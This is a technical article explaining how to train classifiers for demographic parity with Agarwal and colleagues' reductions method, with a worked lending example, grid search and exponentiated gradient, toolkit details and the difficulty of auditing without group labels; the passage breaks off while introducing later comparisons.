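# Training classifiers for demographic parity by reductions, and auditing them without group labels

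## Demographic parity and the three uses of group membership

Demographic parity requires automated decisions to favour every group in a population at the same rate. A lender meets this condition for sex if it approves the same share of women as of men. Demographic parity is one of several competing definitions of fairness in machine learning. Research on fairness in machine learning grew out of the finding that a model can be accurate on average and still disadvantage a whole group.

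Anyone who adopts demographic parity has to build a model that meets it and then check that the model continues to do so. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) proposes running an ordinary learning algorithm repeatedly, with different penalties attached to the training examples each time. Computer scientists call this a reduction because it turns a hard problem into a series of familiar ones. The method needs people's group membership only during training. This is convenient for the firm, but an auditor may have no record from which to count approvals by group.

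### Definitions and a lending example

A classifier is a function h that takes a description of a person, X, and returns 1 for the favourable decision or 0 for the unfavourable one. For a loan, X might include income, payment history and postcode. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as race or sex, and a person's recorded value of A is their group label. Y is the outcome the classifier is trained to predict, which for a loan is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not.

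A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive a 1. Since h takes only the values 0 and 1, its average over a group equals that share, and demographic parity becomes

E[h(X) | A = a] = E[h(X)] for every group a,

where E stands for an average. On the left is the selection rate of group a, on the right the selection rate of everyone together. Put another way, the decision is statistically independent of the group. The parity gap is the selection rate of group a minus that of group b. It runs from −1 to +1, and with two groups parity holds exactly when it is zero. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, call the same quantity demographic disparity.

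Suppose a lender receives the same number of applications from each of two groups, a and b, and sorts the applicants into four cells based on their answers on the form.

| Cell | Part of the city | Share of group a | Share of group b | Probability of repayment | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Accept |
| 2 | North | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Accept |
| 3 | South | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Reject |
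| 4 | South | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Reject |

Within a cell the two groups repay at the same rate. They differ only in how they spread across the cells.

A lender who wants as few mistakes as possible accepts everyone who is more likely than not to repay, which means cells 1 and 2. That selects 70% of group a and 30% of group b, a parity gap of 0.4. The mistakes are the accepted applicants who default and the rejected ones who would have repaid. The four cells hold 30%, 20%, 25% and 25% of all applicants, so the error is

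0.30 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.265,

or 26.5% of applicants. No rule that sees only the cell can do better.

The lender in this example never looked at A, so its model is group-blind, meaning that its inputs leave out the protected attribute. Blindness alone does not improve parity here, because the cell carries information about the group. An applicant in cell 3 is four times as likely to come from b as from a. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, likewise explains that deleting the attribute fails in general because other inputs act as proxies for it.

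### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has a looser test of the same kind. Under guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted jointly with three other federal bodies (EEOC, 1978), enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines gives the example of an employer who hires 60% of white applicants and 48% of Hispanic applicants. The ratio of the two rates is exactly 80%, so the four-fifths rule indicates no adverse impact. But the parity gap is 12 percentage points, so the employer fails demographic parity. Agarwal and colleagues therefore describe parity as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule.

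The agencies' 80% threshold and the parity formula also differ in what a failure means. The agencies called their threshold a rule of thumb, meant to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people. An employer may also keep a test that has adverse impact by showing that it is valid for the job. The parity formula has no such second step, and neither do most of the audits that borrow the 80% figure. Ferrara criticises the habit of comparing a single number with a fixed threshold, which raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

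The rule may not survive much longer in its official form. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, pushes employers into race-based decisions. The guidelines were still in effect at that point. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC's proposed rescission was under White House review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

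The guidelines cover employment, not credit, so the four-fifths figure is only a benchmark for the lender above. The most accurate rule falls well short of it, with group b's selection rate at 43% of group a's.

### Two objections and a reply

Agarwal and colleagues recount two objections to demographic parity, which they credit to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

Parity constrains how many people a lender selects from each group, but not which ones. Suppose the lender keeps accepting cells 1 and 2 from group a, and gives loans to 70% of group b by lottery. The selection rates match, so the parity gap is zero. But 71% of the borrowers from group a repay, compared with 41% of those from group b, and three in ten of the reliable applicants in group b are refused a loan by chance. A later lender might read the defaults as evidence against group b as a whole. Ferrara describes a subtler case, in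 which a model favours a group on one input and penalises it on another, and the two biases cancel out in the final rates.

This objection is strongest against parity as an audit standard. A developer who minimises error subject to parity has no reason to choose a lottery, since it would reduce accuracy. Selection can still be careless for groups with little data, and Agarwal and colleagues mention a classifier that is accurate only for the group with the most data.

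The other objection is that parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever outcomes differ by group. In the example, 56% of group a and 41% of group b would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve only those people, leaving a parity gap of 15 points. To close it, the lender would have to refuse someone who would repay or approve someone who would not. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a different condition, equalised odds, in 2016, partly to avoid this problem. It requires equal selection rates across groups among those who repay, and separately among those who default. Unlike the lottery, the perfect predictor satisfies this condition.

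Defenders of parity can reply that Y is a record that may reflect past discrimination. Ferrara describes a credit model that denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect past redlining, the practice of withholding credit from neighbourhoods because of who lived there. A model that predicted such a record perfectly would reproduce the discrimination in it. Equalised odds does not help, because it uses the same record to judge who deserved a loan.

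The reply has merit, but it does not address the lottery. It gives a reason to distrust a measured difference in outcomes without showing that the true difference is zero. How much of the 15 points comes from past discrimination is a factual question, and no one can answer it from the lender's data.

Even if the lender trusts the record completely, the difference in repayment accounts for only 15 points of the 40-point gap in approvals. The other 25 come from the lender's limited information. The lender knows only each applicant's cell and has to accept or reject everyone in it together, which turns a moderate difference in repayment into a large difference in approvals. The four in ten members of cell 3 who would have repaid get no loan, and most of them belong to group b.

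### To train, to decide, to measure

Group membership can be used at three points. A developer may use it to train a classifier, a lender may use it to decide on an application, and an auditor may use it to measure selection rates afterwards. A model trained with group labels does not necessarily need them as input when it is applied to new cases, though people often assume it does.

Fabris and colleagues similarly distinguish the records that train the classifier, a second set that links inputs to group labels, and the live applicants, for whom the firm has only the inputs. When a developer trains for parity by reductions, the training file already contains inputs, outcomes and group labels, so it can also serve as the second set, but the live applicants still have no group labels.

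A firm can know the group of everyone in its training set without knowing the group of anyone who later applies. A training set is a finite file assembled once, so the firm can fill it with people who volunteered the information, or work with a trusted third party that holds the labels on its behalf. To collect labels after deployment, the firm would have to ask every applicant for as long as the model runs. Fabris and colleagues list several barriers to collection: laws forbid it in some domains, privacy standards push firms to gather as little personal data as they can, and managers fear bad publicity. These barriers can affect development too, so some firms have no labels at either stage. The problem is common enough that most respondents in a survey of industry practitioners, which Fabris and colleagues cite, said that tools for auditing without individual demographic data would be very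 useful.

Researchers sort methods for achieving parity by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model learns, and post-processing adjusts the trained model's decisions without changing the model, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. The stages differ in when they need the group label.

| Method | To train | To decide | To measure by direct count |
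|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Yes | Depends on the method | Yes |
| In-processing, including reductions | Yes | No, if the inputs leave it out | Yes |
| Post-processing | Yes, to fit the adjustment | Yes | Yes |

The entry for pre-processing depends on the method. A developer who reweights the training examples needs group labels only for those examples. But if the developer changes each person's inputs according to their group, they must do the same for every new applicant, so they need to know the applicant's group too.

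Agarwal and colleagues list two drawbacks of post-processing: it needs group labels at decision time, which might not be available, and it is not guaranteed to find the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint. But the same labels make an audit possible. A lender who post-processes has each applicant's group on record and can immediately count approvals by group. A lender using a group-blind model trained by reductions can't make this count, because it doesn't collect applicants' groups to make its decisions.

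Reductions don't quite fit in the middle row. They act during training, but Agarwal and colleagues treat the learning algorithm as a black box, as pre- and post-processing do. The algorithm needs neither the protected attribute nor the definition of fairness. It receives the inputs and the costs of accepting or rejecting each training example, and the parity requirement affects it only through those costs.

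## How the parity constraint becomes a cost for each training example

An ordinary learning algorithm adds up mistakes one example at a time, but demographic parity is a condition on whole groups, so no single loan decision can satisfy or violate it. Agarwal and colleagues connect the two using the fact that a selection rate is an average of individual decisions. A developer can therefore divide a penalty on the rate among the people included in the average.

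### From group rates to individual costs

The developer wants the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity. If r_g is the selection rate of group g in the training data and r is the overall selection rate, parity means r_g − r = 0 for every group.

Both rates are linear in the decisions, as the method requires, because each is a sum of zero-or-one decisions multiplied by fixed numbers. The method cannot handle predictive parity, for instance, which requires accepted borrowers from each group to repay at the same rate, because the classifier determines which borrowers are included in that rate.

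Agarwal and colleagues split each equation into two inequalities, which lets them loosen it:

r_g − r ≤ ε and r − r_g ≤ ε.

The slack ε allows for sampling error, since selection rates in the training data differ somewhat from those in the population. A developer who will accept a small parity gap may also increase ε. In the lending example, the groups are equally large, so the overall rate lies halfway between theirs and a slack of 0.05 permits a parity gap of up to 0.1.

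The next step is standard in optimisation. Instead of forbidding violations, the developer puts a price on them. Each inequality gets a multiplier, a number that is zero or more, and the developer adds the priced violations to the error:

error(h) + Σ_g [ λ_g⁺ (r_g − r − ε) + λ_g⁻ (r − r_g − ε) ].

This expression is called the Lagrangian. The two multipliers of a group pull in opposite directions, so only their difference, λ_g = λ_g⁺ − λ_g⁻, affects the choice of classifier. A positive λ_g pushes the group's selection rate down and a negative one pushes it up. The slack matters when the developer chooses the multipliers, but once they are fixed it adds the same amount for every classifier. That leaves

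error(h) + Σ_g λ_g (r_g − r)

to minimise.

Now count what one acceptance adds to this sum. Suppose the file holds n people, a share p_g of them in group g. Accepting a member of group g raises that group's rate by 1/(n·p_g), and accepting anyone at all raises the overall rate by 1/n. So accepting a person from group A adds λ_A/p_A − Σ_g λ_g to the penalty, divided by n. Each mistake likewise adds 1/n to the error. The whole expression has become an average over people, in which each person's term depends only on the decision about that person:

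C0 = 1{Y ≠ 0}

C1 = 1{Y ≠ 1} + λ_A/p_A − Σ_g λ_g.

C0 is the cost of refusing the applicant, and C1 is the cost of accepting them. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The parity term appears only in C1, because refusing an applicant adds nothing to a selection rate. Dividing by p_A makes this term larger for small groups, where one acceptance changes the selection rate more.

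The rearrangement is exact, so for any given multipliers, the classifier with the lowest total cost also minimises the Lagrangian. The developer still has to find good multipliers.

### A single adjustment for two groups

With two groups this search is easier than it looks. Call the parity charge on accepted members of group a δ. The charges always cancel when weighted by group size, so the charge on members of group b has to be −p_a·δ/p_b. The two multipliers reduce to one number, and the quantity to minimise becomes

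error(h) + p_a · δ · (parity gap).

So δ sets the trade-off between accuracy and parity. In the lending example, where p_a is one half, the lender accepts up to δ/2 points of extra error to reduce the gap by one point. A positive δ raises the penalty for accepting members of group a and lowers it by the same amount for members of group b.

### The weighted training file

Most learning software takes a label and a weight for each example, and the two costs convert easily. Whatever the classifier decides, it incurs at least the smaller cost, and the wrong choice adds the difference. The developer therefore sets the weight to |C0 − C1| and the new label to 1 if C0 is at least C1, and to 0 otherwise. For the lender's two groups this gives:

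| Group and outcome | C0 | C1 | Label and weight at δ = 0.5 | Label and weight at δ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, repaid | 1 | δ | 1, weight 0.5 | 0, weight 0.5 |
| a, defaulted | 0 | 1 + δ | 0, weight 1.5 | 0, weight 2.5 |
| b, repaid | 1 | −δ | 1, weight 1.5 | 1, weight 2.5 |
| b, defaulted | 0 | 1 − δ | 0, weight 0.5 | 1, weight 0.5 |

At δ = 0.5 every label still matches the repayment record, but a borrower from group b who repaid counts three times as much as one from group a who repaid. Once δ passes 1, the label flips to "refuse" for borrowers from group a who repaid and to "accept" for defaulters from group b. The label then depends only on the group, and repayment affects only the weight.

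The procedure uses group membership only at this step. The developer uses A to compute the label and the weight, and can then delete the column before giving the file to the learner. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that implements the method, computes the costs in a function called signed_weights. The sign of C0 − C1 gives the label, and the absolute value gives the weight.

The file still reveals each example's group after the column is deleted. At δ = 0.5, every example with label 1 and weight 0.5 belongs to group a. A third party that holds group labels on a firm's behalf would disclose all of them by handing over the weighted file.

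### The acceptance rule

What would a perfect learner do with these costs? Suppose it had unlimited data and could use any rule at all. It could then decide separately for each possible input x. Let η(x) be the probability that an applicant with inputs x repays, and P(a|x) the share of such applicants who belong to group a. With equal groups, accepting them costs 1 − η(x) + δP(a|x) − δ(1 − P(a|x)) on average, and refusing them costs η(x). Acceptance is cheaper when

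2η(x) − 1 > δ(2P(a|x) − 1).

The left side is the accuracy gained by accepting, and the right side is the average parity charge. At δ = 0 the charge disappears, so the rule is the lender's most accurate one. As δ grows, the accuracy gain needed for acceptance rises for applicants whose inputs are typical of group a and falls for those whose inputs are typical of group b.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the same rule from a different objective. They subtract a multiple of a classifier's error in predicting the group from its error in predicting the outcome, which rewards decisions that reveal little about group membership. If both errors weight false positives and false negatives equally, their optimal classifier is the one above.

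For groups of unequal size the rule becomes

2η(x) − 1 > δ(P(a|x) − p_a)/p_b,

which is equivalent to the form that Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove optimal for continuous data. The comparison is now with group a's share of all applicants. If 80% of applicants belong to group a, then inputs shared by a pool that is 70% group a count as typical of group b, and a positive δ lowers the bar for them.

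A developer could apply the formula directly by estimating η(x) and P(a|x) separately, for instance by logistic regression, and combining the two estimates, as Menon and Williamson suggest. The second estimate is an attribute model, meaning an estimate of the probability of group membership given all of the classifier's inputs. The developer can change δ without retraining anything, but the approach depends on both estimates being good.

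The reduction needs neither estimate. It looks for the rule with the lowest total cost among rules of a given type, such as shallow decision trees, and retrains for every new δ. If that type is too simple to express the ideal rule, the formula is only a guide to what the learner will produce.

### Tracing δ through the lending example

In the lending example each cell has its own switching point.

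| Cell | 2η − 1 | Share of the cell in group a | Average charge for accepting | Accept when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2/3 | δ/3 | δ < 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3/4 | δ/2 | δ < 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1/5 | −3δ/5 | δ > 1/3 |
| 4 | −0.8 | 2/5 | −δ/5 | δ > 4 |

As δ rises, the lender moves through five rules.

| δ | Cells accepted | Selection rate, a | Selection rate, b | Parity gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
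| Below 1/3 | 1, 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 26.5% |
| 1/3 to 0.4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 31.5% |
| 0.4 to 1.8 | 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 35.5% |
| 1.8 to 4 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 53.5% |
| Above 4 | 3, 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 73.5% |

The first change removes the most gap for each point of error. Accepting cell 3 adds 5 points of error and removes 30 points of the gap, or one point of error for every six points of gap. The exchange rate δ/2 reaches one sixth when δ reaches 1/3. Refusing cell 2 comes next because it adds one point of error for every five points of gap it removes. The last two changes widen the gap in the other direction and greatly reduce accuracy, so no lender who wants parity would make them.

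Small changes in δ often leave the resulting rule unchanged. The weighted files shown earlier for δ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5 look very different, and half of the label types in the second contradict the repayment record, but both files lead to the same rule, which accepts cells 1 and 3.

The gap jumps from 0.1 to −0.1 without passing through zero, so no value of δ gives exact parity with a deterministic rule, one that always treats the same inputs the same way. Two deterministic rules do reach exact parity, but no δ leads to either, and both are useless. Accepting everyone has an error of 51.5%, and refusing everyone has an error of 48.5%.

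The gap jumps because the example sorts applicants into a few large cells. When δ crosses 0.4, the lender drops all of cell 2, which contains 30% of group a, at once. Divol and Gaucher show that if inputs vary continuously, so that no share of applicants is concentrated at a single value, the gap changes smoothly with δ and some deterministic rule reaches parity exactly. A finely graded credit score comes close to meeting this condition, but a form with a few tick-boxes or a decision tree with a few leaves does not.

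At exactly δ = 0.4, accepting applicants in cell 2 has the same cost as refusing them, and Menon and Williamson point out that any decision is optimal in a tie. The lender could close the gap by accepting some of these applicants and refusing others, but this requires a randomised classifier, which picks one of several rules at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues' main algorithm produces such classifiers.

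### Grid search

Some developers would rather have a single deterministic classifier, even if it has a small parity gap or loses some accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues propose a grid search for these developers. The developer picks a range of values for δ, trains a classifier at each one, measures its error and parity gap, and keeps the classifier with the best trade-off between the two. In the lending example, the developer would probably keep the rule that accepts cells 1, 2 and 3. Its gap is 0.1, and group b's selection rate is 88% of group a's, which is above the four-fifths benchmark.

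The lender could easily miss the interval between 1/3 and 0.4, though. A grid in steps of 0.25 goes from 0.25 to 0.5, so the search would find gaps of 0.4 and −0.1 but none between them. The gap never increases as δ increases, provided the learner finds the true minimum each time, so a lender who sees the gap change sign between two grid points knows to search between those points.

That proviso is a limitation. Logistic regression, for example, minimises a smooth substitute for the weighted error, so it may not return the classifier with the lowest weighted error. Divol and Gaucher object to a later version of the reduction, built for predicting numbers, arguing that the ideal learner it assumes may not exist in practice. The objection also applies to classification, though less strongly. An imperfect learner does little harm to a grid search, because the developer measures the parity gap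 of each classifier's actual decisions and can discard a bad one, but the best classifier may never appear among the candidates.

The number of groups is a more serious limit. The groups' cost adjustments must still sum to zero when weighted by group size, so with k groups the developer can choose only k − 1 of them freely. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) gives the same count for the ideal classifier under exact parity. It also notes that allowing some slack complicates the problem, because nobody knows in advance which constraints will hold with equality.

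Trying ten values for each multiplier takes ten training runs with two groups, a hundred with three and a thousand with four. Dividing people by sex and into two racial categories already produces four groups. Agarwal and colleagues call the search "prohibitively costly" at that point. Their main algorithm, exponentiated gradient, avoids this search by adjusting the multipliers after each training run in response to the parity violations it finds. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* guide lists both methods.

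### Fixed reweighting

The idea of weighting training examples to reduce a parity gap is older than the reduction. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method they call reweighing, which sets the weights once, before any training. Each example gets the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label),

the frequency that its combination of group and label would have if the two were independent, divided by the frequency it actually has.

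In their example, five men and five women apply for jobs, and four of the men and two of the women succeed. If sex and success were independent, 30% of the applicants would be successful women, but only 20% are, so each successful woman gets a weight of 30/20, or 1.5. By the same calculation, successful men get 0.75, rejected women 0.67 and rejected men 2. In the weighted data, both sexes succeed at the same rate.

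Reweighing takes less computation than the reduction because it needs only one round of counting and one training run. Kamiran and Calders treat relabelling as a separate technique, "massaging", which changes the labels of borderline cases. They consider it more intrusive than reweighing. In the reduction, the same costs determine both the weights and the flipped labels.

A serious weakness of fixed weights is that they can equalize outcomes between groups without reducing the parity gap. In the lending example, borrowers from group a get a weight of 0.87 if they repaid and 1.17 if they defaulted. For group b, the weights are 1.18 and 0.87. Both groups then have a weighted repayment rate of 48.5%, which removes the 15-point difference between them. But the weighted repayment rate is still 56% in cell 2 and only 44% in cell 3, so the most accurate rule still accepts cells 1 and 2, and the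 parity gap is still 0.4.

Kamiran and Calders expected that a classifier trained on balanced data would probably make more balanced decisions, and they found that it did on census records. But balancing the outcomes in the training data doesn't guarantee parity in the classifier's decisions. The lender's fixed weights are close to those the reduction would use at δ = 0.15, which is less than half the δ needed to bring in cell 3. A developer using the reduction would see that the gap had not moved and raise δ, but reweighing has no such parameter to adjust.

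The two sets of weights do not match exactly at any δ. Agarwal and colleagues observe that a grid search can reproduce the fixed weights only if the search is for equalised odds. That search adjusts the costs separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted.

Later work has refined the weights without adding this feedback. *FairWASP* (2023), for example, learns a weight for each example while keeping the weighted data close to the original. The simple version is still common. AIF360, a toolkit that began at IBM, offers it alongside both reductions. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) add in *BiMi Sheets* that researchers often test new methods against a small set of established ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and overlook more recent work.

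## The exponentiated-gradient algorithm, its guarantees and its test results

Exponentiated gradient, the alternative to grid search, starts with no penalty for violating parity and adjusts the penalty after every training run. It returns a mixture of the classifiers from all the runs, which lets it reach exact parity in the lending example.

### Training as a game

Agarwal and colleagues describe the search as a game between two players. The learner picks a classifier to minimize the Lagrangian, which is the error plus each constraint violation times its multiplier. The opponent sets the multipliers to maximize the same quantity, by raising them on whichever constraints the learner violates. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice. Both players are parts of one training program, and only the learner's moves involve machine learning.

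The opponent has a budget B, which caps the sum of the multipliers. It keeps a running score θ for each constraint, starting at zero. With two groups there are four constraints, because each group's selection rate can be too high or too low. Each round goes as follows.

1. The opponent turns the scores into prices: λ_k = B · exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ_j exp(θ_j)).
2. The learner works out the cost of each training example from these prices and trains a classifier, h_t.
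3. The opponent measures how far h_t violates each constraint and updates the scores: θ_k ← θ_k + η · (violation_k − ε).

Here η is the step size and ε is the slack. Adding a fixed amount to a score multiplies its exponential by a fixed factor, so if the learner keeps violating a constraint, that constraint's Lagrange multiplier soon takes up most of the total allowed for all the multipliers. The 1 in the denominator lets the multipliers sum to less than that total, so they can all fall towards zero if every constraint is satisfied by a margin.

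The algorithm does not return the last classifier. After t rounds it forms a randomised classifier, Q̂_t, that gives each of the t classifiers the same probability, and it averages the multipliers in the same way to get λ̂_t. It then calculates how much either player could still gain against the other's average:

ν_t = max{ L(Q̂_t, λ̂_t) − min_h L(h, λ̂_t), max_λ L(Q̂_t, λ) − L(Q̂_t, λ̂_t) }.

Computing the first term takes one extra training run. The second needs none, because the opponent's best move is always to put the whole budget on the most violated constraint, or to use none of it if the learner violates no constraint. Training stops when ν_t falls to the developer's chosen tolerance ν.

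### The lending example, round by round

Suppose the lender sets B = 1 and η = 2 and allows no slack. In the first round, all four multipliers are equal, so they cancel out and the learner accepts cells 1 and 2. Group a's selection rate is then 20 points above the overall rate, and group b's is 20 points below it. The scores for "a too high" and "b too low" rise to 0.4, and the other two fall to −0.4. In the second round, these scores produce a penalty of δ = 0.31, slightly below the 1/3 at which cell 3 becomes worth accepting.

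| Round | δ | Cells accepted | Parity gap in this round | Parity gap of the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1, 3 | −0.1 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1, 3 | −0.1 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1, 3 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 1, 3 | −0.1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

From the sixth round on, the learner alternates indefinitely between the last two rules. Each of these classifiers has a gap of 10 points in one direction or the other, but the gap of the average keeps shrinking and is 1.2 points after 50 rounds.

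The average approaches a half-and-half mixture of the rule that accepts cells 1, 2 and 3 and the rule that accepts cells 1 and 3. This mixture selects 65% of each group and has an error of 33.5%. No rule that uses only the cell can reach exact parity with a lower error. At δ = 0.4, the error plus 0.2 times the gap is at least 33.5% for every such rule, so a rule with no gap must have an error of at least 33.5%. Exact parity therefore raises the lender's error by 7 percentage points compared with its most accurate rule.

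With a tolerance of 0.01 the lender would stop after 17 rounds, with a gap of 2.9 points and an error of 33.0%.

This happens only if the budget B is large enough. When two groups are the same size, the charge δ equals λ_a − λ_b, so it cannot exceed B. With B = 0.3, the charge would never reach 1/3, and the learner would accept cells 1 and 2 in every round.

### What the theorems guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the algorithm reaches the tolerance ν in at most

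16 B² log(2|A| + 1) / ν²

rounds, where |A| is the number of groups and log is the natural logarithm. The step size has to be small, ν/(8B). Extra groups add little. Going from two groups to twenty multiplies the bound by only 2.3.

The budget and the tolerance matter far more. With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the bound is 16 × 100 × 1.609 / 0.0001, or about 26 million rounds. At one second per training run, that is about ten months of computing. AIF360 stops after 50 rounds by default. With that many rounds and the same budget, even the best step size guarantees only that ν_t is below 7.2, which is useless because the error rate cannot exceed 1.

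The bound covers the worst case, and actual runs can finish much sooner. For the lender's settings, the bound is about 258,000 rounds, but the run above finished in 17, with a step size far larger than the theorem permits. A developer does not have to rely on the bound, since the stopping rule measures ν_t directly.

Once a run has met the tolerance, a second theorem limits how bad the resulting classifier can be. With high probability, and with slack set to match the sampling error,

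error(Q̂) ≤ error(Q*) + 2ν + Õ(n^−α)

|r_g − r| ≤ (1 + 2ν)/B + Õ(n_g^−α) for every group g.

Q* is the most accurate randomised classifier of the chosen type that satisfies parity exactly. The number of training examples is n, of which n_g come from group g. The rates are population rates. The Õ terms represent sampling error, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. For most types of classifier α is 1/2, so the sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

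The term (1 + 2ν)/B appears because a finite budget B limits the penalty for a violation. A violation of size v adds a penalty of B·v and can reduce the learner's error by at most 1, so a violation much larger than 1/B never benefits the learner. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the term is 10.2 percentage points, so even 26 million rounds guarantee only that each group's rate is within about 10 points of the overall rate, before any sampling error. With the lender's budget of 1, the term exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. The lender's run still approaches parity because closing the last of the gap raises error by less than the penalty the opponent can impose for leaving it open.

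A developer has to increase the budget and tighten the tolerance together for both terms to shrink as the sample grows. The bound on the number of rounds then grows with the square of the sample size, so 100 times as many examples could require 10,000 times as many rounds.

The sampling term for each group depends on that group's own sample size. If a training set has 10,000 people from group a and 400 from group b, the term for b is five times the term for a. Collecting more data from group a will not help group b much.

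Both the theorem and the slack ε limit how far a group's rate can be from the overall rate, so the parity gap can reach 2ε, as it can for the lender's two equal groups. If one of two groups makes up 80% of the applicants, the overall rate is close to that group's rate, and the gap is at most 1.25ε. With three or more groups, the rates of two small groups can again differ by 2ε. A developer who wants every gap below 5 points should set ε to 0.025.

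These guarantees assume that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest total cost in every round. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, prove a version for a learner that may miss the minimum by up to τ, but the final guarantee then depends on τ, which is unknown in practice. A learner that misses the minimum can also make the algorithm stop too early, because the stopping rule uses the same learner to check whether a better classifier exists.

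### The method in Fairlearn and AIF360

Fairlearn implements the algorithm in its ExponentiatedGradient class. The developer supplies any learner that accepts weighted examples and chooses a constraint, such as demographic parity. By default, the algorithm runs for at most 50 rounds with an initial step size of 2. The parameter eps sets the budget to 1/eps and defaults to 0.01, which gives a budget of 100. The developer can set the slack separately, as a difference between rates or as a ratio. If the developer sets no tolerance, the software derives one from the statistical uncertainty in measuring the classification error.

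With a budget of 100 and a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem's bound is about 2.6 billion rounds. One reason 50 rounds can be enough is that Fairlearn adds a step to the published algorithm. By default, it solves a small optimisation problem after each round to find the best mixture of all the classifiers found so far, rather than weighting them equally. In the lending example, after three rounds the software could combine the two rules it had found, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, and reach exact parity with an error of 33.7%. After six rounds it would have the half-and-half mixture, with an error of 33.5%.

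To make a decision, the software adds up the probabilities of the classifiers that would accept the applicant and compares the total with a random number between 0 and 1, as sample code from Fairlearn shows. In the lending example, the total is 1 for cells 1 and 3, 0.5 for cell 2 and 0 for cell 4.

The developer passes the group labels to Fairlearn separately from the inputs, and only for training. The developer can also leave a column for race or sex among the inputs, but the model will then need that column for every new applicant. AIF360's version, a wrapper around Fairlearn's code, has an option called drop_prot_attr that removes protected attributes from the training data. The option is on by default, so the model is group-blind unless the developer turns it off.

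Defrance and colleagues could not find a clear statement in either toolkit's documentation of whether the method handles more than two groups or several attributes at once. The Alan Turing Institute's practitioner guide, *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, warns of slow convergence and of sensitivity to the step size and tolerance. Boubekraoui and colleagues varied the step size from 1 to 10 in their own version and eps from 0 to 0.1. Their results were mostly stable, with exceptions mainly on the two data sets with the most possible outcomes.

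### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on four data sets:

- US census records of 48,842 people, used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute
- 7,918 defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data, used to predict reoffending, with race as the protected attribute
- 20,649 law students, used to predict who would pass the bar exam, with race as the protected attribute
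- 60,420 people from a Dutch census, used to predict who had a prestigious occupation, with sex as the protected attribute.

They also ran the US census task with four groups, formed by combining sex with a white/non-white split. In each case they trained on a random 75% of the records and tested on the other 25%, using logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees as the learners. They compared their method with an unconstrained classifier, Kamiran and Calders's reweighting and relabelling, and the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues.

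Most of the methods could remove much or all of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where the relative rise in error was largest. The reduction matched or beat the competing methods, up to statistical uncertainty. Reweighting gave efficient trade-offs but often left a substantial disparity, and relabelling was frequently inefficient. Post-processing made the disparity indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more error than the reduction had at a similar disparity. Where grid search was feasible, it did almost as well as exponentiated gradient on the test data.

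These results provide little evidence about group-blind models, because the researchers included the group label A among the inputs to make the comparison with post-processing fair. Their classifiers could therefore treat two people differently even if they differed only in A. A group-blind model has to close the gap between groups using the other inputs alone. This can reduce accuracy further, and the experiments did not measure by how much.

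### Later comparisons

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) posed the largest challenge to the method. It argues that earlier studies compared fairness methods unfairly, because the methods often started from underlying models of different quality and because post-processing had to meet the constraint exactly while other methods were allowed some violation.

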